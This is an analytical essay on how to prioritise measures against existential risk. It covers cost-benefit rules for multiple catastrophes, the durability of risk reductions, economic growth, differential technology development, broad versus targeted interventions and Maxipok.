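Starting with the best project and adding others can also give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, society would be willing to give up half its consumption to avert a large catastrophe, and doing so would cost a third of consumption. It would be willing to give up 37.5% to avert either of two smaller catastrophes, which would cost 20% each. If society could avert only one, it should choose the large catastrophe, but the best policy is to avert both smaller ones and not the large one.

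The general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. Martin and Pindyck convert the willingness to pay for each project into a benefit B and its cost into a cost K, both measured as changes in welfare. Society should then choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s).

In the example with three catastrophes, the large one has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and each smaller one has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Averting only the large one scores 2/1.5 = 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting only the two smaller ones scores 2.2/1.25² = 1.41.

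They also applied the rule to rough figures for seven catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The answer depended on η, a number for how much more a loss matters to people who are already poor. With η = 2, the value in the first example, society should avert everything except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the figures speculative, and the large change in the answer between the two values of η is a good reason not to rely on either list.

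The framework also covers a single policy that averts several catastrophes, in which case society receives the sum of the benefits but pays only once. In the rough figures, averting nuclear terrorism and averting bioterrorism each cost 3% of consumption. With η = 4, averting bioterrorism isn't worth its 3% cost, but by the formula society should pay up to about 4.8% for one policy that averts both.

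Averting one extinction risk makes it more valuable to avert another, because there is a better chance of a future left to protect. On Ord's figures, eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would raise the chance of survival by 2.8 percentage points today, and by 3.1 if somebody had already eliminated the risk from AI. The effect is the opposite in Martin and Pindyck's examples, where catastrophes reduce consumption, because a richer society suffers less from losing a given share of its consumption.

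The effect of costs also depends on who is paying. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when the projects are few and very small relative to the economy. A foundation with a million dollars to give can therefore ignore their result, because its spending won't noticeably change world consumption, but a government considering spending several per cent of national income on protection has to take it into account.

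## Temporary and lasting reductions in risk

The break-even rule compares measures by how much they reduce each risk, so a vaccine stockpile that expires in ten years can score as well as a treaty that lasts for centuries. Toby Ord devised a simple model that shows how much this difference in duration matters, and the philosopher David Thorstad developed it in *High risk, low reward*.

### One century or every century

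In the model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century also carries the same chance of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

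Suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risk. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving brings the value of this century, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The measure is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v,

however large r is. Halving a 20% risk prevents ten times as many catastrophes this century as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long on average.

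If the measure instead makes the same cut in every century, r falls to (1 − f)r for good, and the gain is

v/((1 − f)r) − v/r = (v/r) × f/(1 − f).

With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the temporary cut is worth 0.1v and the permanent one about 0.56v, or 5.6 times as much. With r = 0.01, the permanent cut is worth 111 times as much. Durability therefore matters most to people who think the risk is low, because they expect more centuries in which a lasting measure could help.

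Few measures will last for ever, but when risk is high, a temporary measure can have much of the value of a permanent one, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to benefit from the later reductions. With r = 0.2, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.25v if it lasts three centuries and 0.35v if it lasts five, which is nearly two thirds of the value of a permanent cut.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. With a total risk of 20% per century and fairly high estimates of biological risk, the programme would cost $50 to $200 per year of life saved if the reduction lasted indefinitely, but $250 to $1,000 if it lasted only one century.

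### Which measures last

Ord expects some cross-cutting measures to keep working for a long time, such as research on existential risk, institutions that manage it and a more prudent civilisation. Others can be short-lived. Good relations between two governments may not outlast the next change of leader, and a team of forecasters disbands when its funding ends.

Some direct measures also have lasting effects. Once someone finds a reliable way to align AI systems, people can keep using it, and astronomers who have calculated an asteroid's orbit can predict its path for decades.

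However, a direct measure stays useful only while the hazard it targets remains dangerous. Suppose each century brings a new technology with a 20% chance of causing extinction, and older technologies no longer pose a risk. A measure that permanently cuts the risk from this century's technology by 10% is then worth only 0.1v. A cross-cutting measure that also cuts the risk from every later technology by 10% is worth 0.56v. If the same technology threatened humanity in every century, the two measures would be equally good.

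### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. In Thorstad's version, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

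The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries and is always less than v. The second is the benefit of reaching the safe period and can be enormous. The table gives the total for a 10% cut in a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

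A short time of perils also weakens the case for very durable measures, because a measure needs to last through the dangerous period but gains little value by lasting longer. For example, when two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut in risk is worth 16v if it lasts one century and 32.4v if it lasts two, but a third century adds less than 0.1v.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall as far and as fast as this requires. One argument that it will is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared equally about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as theirs do, which he thinks falls far short of the necessary change. Institutions could also give more weight to future generations, but voters might reject a government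 much more patient than they are.

Another argument is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural hazards make up very little of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection against a hostile AI system or a pathogen that travellers could carry there.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. *Summary* (Harris 2023) condensed Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader called Larks objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in the hypothesis. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what could keep risk at 10% per century for ever, since a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything possible would face few surprises and could build defences against the dangers it knew. A third, titotal, pointed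 out that a modest improvement would not be enough, because an AI system that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

These objections make the time of perils doubtful, but even a small probability that it is real greatly raises the expected value of reducing risk. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that he gives too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose somebody gives a 10% chance to the two-century case with a later risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v, of which 1.6v comes from the case they consider unlikely. They should therefore choose measures mainly for how well they would work in a short time of perils.

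### Existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". In *What is existential security?*, MichaelA (2020) quotes Ord's explanation of why the risk has to stay low. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

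A steady risk could also be low enough. MichaelA gives the example of an annual risk of 1 in 100 trillion, which adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord distinguishes getting through the next few decades from building safeguards that protect later generations, and he thinks people can work on both at the same time. He doesn't think the second task must become harder each century, because institutions and knowledge can carry over, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

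Thorstad is less hopeful because each generation has to cooperate with people it will never meet. Later generations may abandon a safeguard to save money, and its founders cannot punish them. This is a serious problem for institutions that need continual funding, but less so for knowledge, which people can keep using without renewing an agreement. However, that knowledge may also help somebody cause harm.

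### Yearly risks and single transitions

Researchers call a risk a state risk if it builds up for as long as a dangerous situation continues. While countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, for example, each year brings another chance of a false alarm. A transition risk comes from a particular change, such as the first development of AI systems that humans can no longer control, and ends once humanity has come through that change safely.

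Suppose nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year, or about 9.5% over a century. Halving the annual risk for the first ten years would lower the total by about 0.45 percentage points, and halving it for the whole century would lower the total by about ten times as much. Now suppose a transition carries a single 10% risk. A safeguard that halves this risk removes five percentage points if it is in place at the right time, even if it lasts only a year, but it has no effect if it arrives a year late.

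AI may involve both kinds of risk. A method that aligns the first very powerful system won't necessarily work on its successors, and someone could misuse a well-aligned system years later.

### Delay

Cross-cutting measures often take a long time to work. Students need years to become officials, and a new international institution has to earn governments' trust. If 60% of a risk falls within the next ten years and a reform takes ten years to work, the reform can affect only the remaining 40%.

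The share of the total risk that a measure removes is its percentage cut multiplied by the share of the risk that comes while it is working. If 60% of the risk comes in the first ten years, a direct project that cuts the risk by 10% during those years removes 6% of the total. The reform would have to cut the remaining 40% by 15% to do as well. If only 20% of the risk came in the first ten years, the direct project would remove 2% of the total, and the reform would match it by cutting the later risk by just 2.5%.

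Many reforms do some good before they are complete. If this one reached full strength steadily over ten years, and the early risk were spread evenly over those years, it would have on average half its full effect on the early 60% of the risk, and its full effect on the later 40%. A reform that eventually cut the risk by 10% would then remove 7% of the total, slightly more than the direct project would.

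Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has a strong reason to favour measures that work quickly, especially against AI risk. Delay matters less for risks that could persist through the century, such as nuclear war.

### Faster growth

The pace of technological progress affects nearly every human-made risk, so changing it is a cross-cutting measure. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding it up will usually lower the total risk in the long run.

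State risk is an annual risk that depends only on the current level of technology. Suppose humanity passes through each level once, and one dangerous level carries a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe. Spending ten years at that level creates a total risk of about 2%, and passing through it twice as fast reduces the total to about 1%. Staying there permanently would make an eventual catastrophe almost certain.

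The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the annual risks over all future time. Survival is possible only if X is finite, which requires the annual risk to fall towards zero. Faster progress lowers X if X is finite, but if X is infinite, a catastrophe is inevitable however fast progress is.

The next step is to explain why the risk might fall. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that society allows itself after paying for safety. Consumption is A × x, and the annual risk is

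δ × A^α × x^β,

where δ, α and β are constants. Technology makes the world more dangerous because α is above zero. But β is larger than α, so a society that keeps its consumption fixed and spends all further gains on safety will become safer.

A government balances consumption against survival when it decides how much to spend on safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the government spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the government spends more. If the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, the risk falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for inequality and, later, pollution.

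Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the current risk at about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Their formula implies that the annual risk eventually halves only about every 170 years, so the time of perils ends gradually.

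In the simulation, a ten-year jump in technological progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting every risk in Ord's table by 5% would raise it by 0.8 points, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ. A ten-year jump is far beyond what any foundation could achieve, so even if the argument is right, promoting general growth looks like a weak way for a small funder to reduce risk.

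The conclusion is less clear for transition risk. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up, faster growth can increase the total risk. A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) still concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high. But a passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's business essay *Strategy* (2026), adds that the trade-off between the two kinds of risk can make that rate finite, which means growth can be too fast.

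### Objections to the growth argument

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) found Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the argument inconclusive because it considers only one factor. In their example, the risk from AI depends on the values of the governments and companies most powerful when AI reaches human level. If those values tend to improve over time, faster growth could bring human-level AI before its developers are ready to use it well.

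Whether this objection succeeds depends on how fast preparation lowers the risk from AI compared with how fast other risks accumulate in the meantime. Suppose each year of delay lowers the risk from AI's arrival by 0.1 percentage points, and well-aligned AI would end all other risks. Bringing AI forward by ten years would then add one percentage point of risk from AI. It would remove about half a point of other risk if those risks total 0.05% a year, and about two points if they total 0.2% a year, so it is worth doing only in the second case.

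Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge a similar limit. Their result for state risk assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together, or that governments respond well. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

Thorstad also criticised the earlier version for treating consumption, not technology, as the cause of risk. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the newer model, in which risk rises with the level of technology. His doubt that governments will spend the right amount on safety still applies. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to spend too little.

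Competition makes this worse. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early draft, points out that fear of conquest can make governments build dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same resources, they put more into speed, and if the potential market is large enough, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Under such competition, growth might make safety more affordable without leading anyone to spend more on it.

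### Speeding up some technologies and not others

Society can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders, under the name differential technology development. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as fail-safes, from those that defend against it, such as vaccines, and those that offer a less dangerous substitute, such as solar power in place of coal.

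Suppose that a cheap tool for designing pathogens will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 20, and that the risk in between is 0.5% a year.

| Change | Tool arrives | Defence arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 4.9% |
| All technology advances twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 2.5% |
| Only the tool advances twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 20 | 7.2% |
| The defence arrives five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 15 | 2.5% |

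Bringing one defence forward by five years does as much good here as doubling the pace of all technology, and is surely easier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of research in general. The principle applies to many hazards, but most projects based on it are direct measures, such as a faster vaccine programme, which helps only with pandemics.

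The main criticism is that people often cannot tell which technologies will protect them, or cannot advance those technologies without also advancing dangerous ones. Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids for this reason. The same technology may also make it possible to push an asteroid towards the Earth, and he thinks military and mining uses could create more risk than the technology removes. Research on vaccines can also reveal how a virus might evade them.

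The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would probably break down within a decade. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on suppressing a technology permanently. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI may arrive soon. In the table, changing the timing of one defence by five years halves the risk, even though everybody eventually has both technologies.

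## Arguments for targeted and for broad work

If people often cannot tell which technologies will protect them, broad work that strengthens society may be safer than targeted work on one technology or danger.

### Altruists of the past

Several writers independently argued for broad work by imagining altruists in earlier centuries. Beckstead (2013) described a man in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants future people to have rapid long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would have been useless, because he knew almost nothing about how a telephone might work. He would have done more good by becoming a teacher or by resisting political and religious threats to science.

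In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew hardly any of modern economics, physics or biology. The altruist would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed correctly that peace, good institutions and philosophical reflection would matter. The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions adds an example from the writer Gwern Branwen. An Englishman in 1500 decides that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task, so he spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could have made a small contribution through ordinary work, investment or science, because economic growth eventually paid for vaccines and rockets.

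The argument has three premises:

1. People in earlier centuries who picked one specific long-term problem would nearly always have picked badly.
2. They would have done more good by improving education, peace, science or prosperity.
3. People today know about as little of the future as they did.

Toby Ord rejects the claim that people today are in the same position as people in 1500. According to the EA Forum entry, he points out that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. Targeted work can therefore address risks that did not exist in 1500. In Ord's table, named hazards account for about 72% of the summed risk, and the two catch-all categories account for the rest.

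Beckstead's story also depends on conditions that many existential risks do not meet. He told it while discussing whether people should directly pursue outcomes of infinite value, and he said it works only if future people will want the same thing and be far better at achieving it, and if nobody has an effective way to work on it yet. Telephones in 1500 meet these conditions, but engineered pandemics fail the last one, because laboratories can already check DNA orders and search wastewater for new pathogens. People also cannot rely on more capable descendants to solve a problem that could prevent those descendants from existing.

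Tomasik limited his conclusion to guesses about problems "more than a few decades out", so it does not cover an AI catastrophe that might happen in the next ten years. He added that anyone who could identify the right problem with decent precision would have a lot of leverage. Some specific targets were good even in 1800. Edward Jenner had published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, and vaccination eventually eradicated the disease.

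The second premise is doubtful too, at least if the goal is to lower existential risk, because history so far doesn't show that broad progress makes extinction less likely. Centuries of education, science and growth made people healthier and richer, but they also produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. On Ord's estimates, total risk is now more than a thousand times as high as natural risk alone. Growth may still eventually lower the risk, and Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, suggests that society should concentrate on growth first and spend more on existential risk as it gets richer.

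The argument for broad work is much stronger for hazards that nobody can name yet. In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb. Someone who wants to lower the risk in 2150 may know as little about the weapons of that time as Bentham knew about nuclear physics, and would have to rely mostly on broad work.

### Neglectedness

Ord's other main argument, as reported in the EA Forum entry, is that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. If funders take the best opportunities first, an extra dollar should do more good in targeted work. Reasonable people disagree about how useful broad work is, but Ord thinks the funding gap is large enough to outweigh such disagreements.

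The funding gap strongly favors targeted work under a simple model in which doubling a field's funding does the same amount of good however much the field already has. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to existing funding. If broad work receives 20,000 times as much money as targeted work, an extra dollar for broad work does more good only if doubling all broad funding would lower existential risk more than 20,000 times as much as doubling all targeted funding. If doubling targeted funding would remove even 1% of existential risk, doubling broad funding would have to remove more than 200 times the total risk, which is impossible.

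So it matters what the 20,000 includes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, estimates that a tenfold increase in funding for projects to make advanced AI safe and beneficial would cost $1.5 billion. That implies these projects received at most about $170 million a year. If all targeted work received $300 million a year, 20,000 times as much would be $6 trillion, or about a twentieth of the world economy. A sum that large has to include ordinary schools, universities and a good deal of normal government spending.

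Hardly anybody funds education to lower existential risk, so cheap ways to lower it through education may remain. A country can spend billions on universities without ever teaching its future officials to judge the probability of rare disasters. Funders who share a goal can reasonably be assumed to take the best opportunities first, but school budgets mostly serve other goals.

Funding also differs greatly between kinds of broad work, which the total doesn't show. Founders Pledge's figures are consistent with yearly philanthropic budgets of $2.5 million for backchannel diplomacy and $100 million for catastrophic biological risk. With those budgets, the doubling model implies that an extra dollar does more good in diplomacy unless doubling the biological budget would do over 40 times as much good as doubling the diplomatic one. Neglectedness can therefore favour a broad measure over a targeted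 one.

But that comparison depends on which spending is counted. Governments spend billions on their foreign ministries, and some of that money pays for the same kind of conversation. Whether backchannel diplomacy is neglected depends on how much it achieves that official diplomats can't.

Ord is right that some targeted work receives very little funding. The international convention that bans biological weapons had a budget of $1.4 million, according to his book, as cited in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh gave two reasons to expect underinvestment in preventing extinction. Much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot pay for it, and safety is a global public good, so every country benefits whether or not it contributes. Both reasons also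 apply to broad measures whose main benefit is a lower risk of extinction.

### Benefits in the present

Schools receive much more money than asteroid detection, largely because they are useful now. Greaves and Tarsney build on this to argue that broad measures tend to have large present benefits, which attract governments and donors who may have no interest in existential risk. By the time a donor who does care about existential risk contributes, further progress is expensive, perhaps so expensive that the money would do more good if spent on bed nets.

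Greaves and Tarsney think it is fairly clear that broad measures such as better schooling lower existential risk, but not by how much. Better schools could produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, as well as the scientists and officials to carry them out. They are more doubtful about attempts to improve humanity's moral values permanently, because huge numbers of motivated people have been pushing values in competing directions for thousands of years.

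In a model from *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, policymakers divide a fixed budget among possible disasters to save as many people now alive as they can. They should move money between disasters until the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of present lives. Given that spending, a funder who also cares about future generations should add money wherever each present life saved brings the largest long-term benefit.

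Suppose the last million dollars spent on either seasonal influenza vaccines or defences against a pathogen that would kill everyone saves ten lives on average. Those ten lives are nearly all the benefit of the influenza vaccines. For the pathogen defences, saving an average of ten lives out of eight billion means a 1 in 800 million chance of preventing human extinction. Policymakers would be indifferent between the two, but the pathogen defences are far better for a funder trying to reduce existential risk. Most school spending is like the influenza vaccines, because its present benefits are large compared with its effect on extinction risk.

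Real governments do not divide their budgets so neatly, and Greaves and Tarsney name two exceptions. One is long-range forecasting, which could show when dangerous AI systems are likely to arrive and who will build them. They propose training more professional forecasters, organising their work better and applying the results.

The other exception is health care in poor countries. More than half of the world's countries do not meet the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations, and raising them to those standards would help detect a pandemic wherever it began. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced by a 2017 estimate that this would be worth the money even if its only benefit were a lower risk of extinction. They call such work indirect because it takes many steps to reduce that risk, but it is direct under the definition given earlier because it mainly addresses pandemics.

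Better clinics in poor countries and long-term forecasting both have present benefits but still lack money. The people who would gain most from the clinics have little to spend and no vote in rich countries. An official who pays for a twenty-year forecast will probably have left office before anyone can check it. Present benefits seem to attract funding mainly when the people who receive them can pay or vote, so a funder looking for neglected broad work should start with measures whose beneficiaries can do neither.

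Greaves and Tarsney therefore find it highly plausible that at least some of these broad objectives deserve a higher priority because of their effect on existential risk.

### Effects that nobody foresees

Tomasik gives another argument for broad work, using safer seat belts as an example. They prevent deaths, but the people they save will eat more chickens and fish, which is bad for the animals. Safer cars may also encourage driving and therefore parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals whose lives are short and painful. More driving also warms the climate, which could make countries less stable. Each of these effects is big enough to change whether safer seat belts are good overall, so one can't stop at an arbitrary point and assume that the remaining effects cancel out.

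Tomasik concludes that people should prefer actions that seem good across many scenarios, such as promoting cooperation, democracy and careful reflection. Future generations could then deal with problems that nobody understands today. Socrates, for example, could not have discovered whether the Higgs boson exists, but he did encourage people to think. Tomasik denies that this is merely a preference for safety, because he thinks many specific actions are about as likely to do harm as good and so have an expected value close to zero.

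The seat-belt reasoning also applies to broad measures, usually with more force, because they work through longer chains of events. Suppose a measure has five steps between it and existential risk, and each step has a 10% chance of reversing the effect. The expected benefit is then 0.8⁵, or 33%, of what it would be without reversals. If each step instead had a 10% chance of failing without reversing the effect, 59% would remain. With a 30% chance of reversal at each step, only 1% remains. A two-step measure keeps 64% of its expected benefit when the chance of reversal at each step is 10%, and 16% when it is 30%.

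Supporters of broad work also disagree about which broad goals are safe. According to Tomasik, Beckstead listed four in a 2013 talk: coordination, people's capabilities, good motives and access to information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives but doubts the other two, because capable and well-informed people can also build dangerous things faster. He leaves economic growth and technology off his list, although Branwen recommends growth. Beckstead said that broad approaches are more likely than targeted ones to strengthen bad things along with good ones.

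The effect of economic growth on existential risk can depend on the time horizon, even within a single model. The draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that growth lowers the risk of extinction in the long run, but a reader noticed that faster growth seemed to raise it over the first hundred years. Someone who expects the decisive danger this century would therefore judge growth differently from someone who looks a thousand years ahead.

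To judge whether a conclusion is likely to survive further discoveries, Tomasik suggests listing the important considerations found so far, scoring each one, and treating them as a sample of those still to come. In his example, a boy named Andrew keeps changing his mind about donating blood as he learns of considerations that score +3, −5, −2, +10 and −1. The average is +1 with a standard error of 2.6, so Andrew can hardly guess whether the next consideration will favor donating. For "start fights with random people on the street", nearly every consideration is negative, so the next one probably will be too.

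This gives some support to work on peace between great powers, where most known considerations are favourable, and less to general growth, where there are large considerations on both sides. The scores are subjective, though, and people may find the considerations they are looking for. Tomasik also reports Magnus Vinding's objection that one discovery can change the meaning of many others.

Beckstead concluded in 2013 that broad approaches look more robustly good but some targeted ones may have outsized returns. That view of broad approaches still seems fair for measures such as cooperation between governments, but it is too generous to broad work as a whole.

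### Suspicious convergence

In a 2016 essay, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later worked on biosecurity, warned against "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, someone argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the same donation were best by both standards. More likely, he had already decided to support the opera.

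Somebody who has supported education for years may read about existential risk and conclude that education is also the best way to reduce it. If 100 projects were ranked by that person's original standard and again by how much they reduce existential risk, and the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that the same project came top of both would be 1 in 100. In reality the rankings are related, since a competent government can both run good schools and contain an epidemic. It is therefore reasonable to expect a project that is good by one standard to be fairly good by the other, but much less reasonable to expect it to be the best.

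In 2008 Tomasik asked people at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which important projects they had that other groups did not. The answers sounded like ordinary research in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science. He first concluded that the institute's work wasn't so important, but later decided that similar academic work was more important than he had realised. Either conclusion fits what he heard. If the second is right, many existing activities may be nearly as good as work aimed at the future.

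One can test a suspected convergence by asking how the project would change if lowering existential risk were its only purpose. An education charity with that purpose would probably teach future engineers and civil servants about particular dangers rather than try to raise reading scores in general. If its supporters would dislike that change, they probably value the charity mainly for other reasons, which may be good ones. The same question applies to targeted work, since a programmer who loves machine learning may also conclude too easily that machine learning research is what the world needs most.

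Lewis (2018) later examined a convergence of this kind in detail in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. Many people value preventing extinction mainly for the sake of future generations, and the paper separately calculates what it is worth to people already alive. This calculation is much better evidence than assuming that both standards must agree.

### Survival and the quality of the future

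The arguments so far treat reducing existential risk as the goal. Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written for the research group Forethought.

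In the main example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make every later time 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it makes catastrophe less likely.

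Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action's total effect is

(new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K).

The first part is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second is the effect on how good the future is if we survive. If K is 100 without the world government and 95 with it, the calculation is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. The world government would then do more harm than good, and would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

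The second part of the formula matters more for broad work than for most targeted work. Deflecting an asteroid would barely change politics or culture, but new global institutions or school reforms would, even if no catastrophe threatened. On Ord's figures, making every surviving future 1% better is worth about as much as cutting every existential risk by 5%. Judging measures only by their effect on existential risk therefore undervalues broad work that also improves the future, and overvalues broad work that makes it worse.

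Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons to believe it:

- Any decent civilisation might eventually discover what is right and act on it. They answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could avoid learning it.
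- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations might come close to it. They reply that badness probably has no such limit, so some surviving futures could be terrible.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than all others that a future is worth almost nothing without it. They are unsure about this, but note that different groups might divide the resources of space between them. The value of the future would then depend on how much went to the groups that used their share well.

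Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some choices made this century could become permanent. An AI system that copies itself and checks its copies for changes could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and whoever first settles a distant star system might be able to defend it against everyone else. They consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, they recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, for example by adding clauses to major treaties that require later generations to reapprove them.

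The most practical reply is that people don't know how to improve the far future deliberately. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that researchers know the likely sources of existential risk and at least some ways to reduce them, but that efforts to improve later centuries have little evidence behind them and might do good in some futures and harm in others. A commenter, NickLaing, answered with a list of movements that improved the world, including those for the abolition of slavery and votes for women. These movements mostly succeeded by winning specific legal changes in their own time, so they are better evidence for working on present injustices than for planning for the distant future.

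Other commenters thought AI could make long-term influence easier, because stable AI systems or institutions might pursue the same goals for a very long time. Davidmanheim replied that making such systems safe is the alignment problem, which most people would regard as work on existential risk. So they disagreed partly about how to classify the same research.

Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that improving the future is a larger and more neglected problem than ensuring survival, but concedes that it is probably less tractable. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would on average achieve 10% of its potential. Eliminating all existential risk would raise expected value by a quarter. Raising the average from 10% to 20% would double it, but nobody has a tested method for doing so.

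The world government example is still a sound objection to using existential risk as the only measure, although it assumes people know the loss would be 5%, which in practice they would not. They might well be able to tell that a proposal gives a few officials permanent power over everyone else, and that should count against it even if it lowers the risk of extinction. Maxipok was only a rule of thumb, and Bostrom himself said the idea of existential risk is less useful if futures vary gradually in value.

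### Facts and values

Supporters of broad and targeted work disagree mostly about facts: how much of the coming risk comes from hazards people can already name, how soon it will arrive, how much an extra dollar achieves in a field that already has billions, whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely, and whether treaties and constitutions can last for thousands of years. Evidence could in principle change their views on all of these questions, though the evidence on growth may arrive too late to be useful.

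Other disagreements would remain even if everybody agreed on the facts. Two people might predict the same loss of freedom under a world government, but one might think it would remove 5% of the future's value and the other might think half. People also disagree about how bad the lives of wild animals are, which determines whether Tomasik's parking lots count as a benefit. Tomasik considers people who care mostly about preventing suffering, who might regard even wisdom as harmful if a wiser civilisation spread life, and suffering with it, through space. He thinks wisdom would probably still be good by their standards, because wiser people would be more willing to compromise with them.

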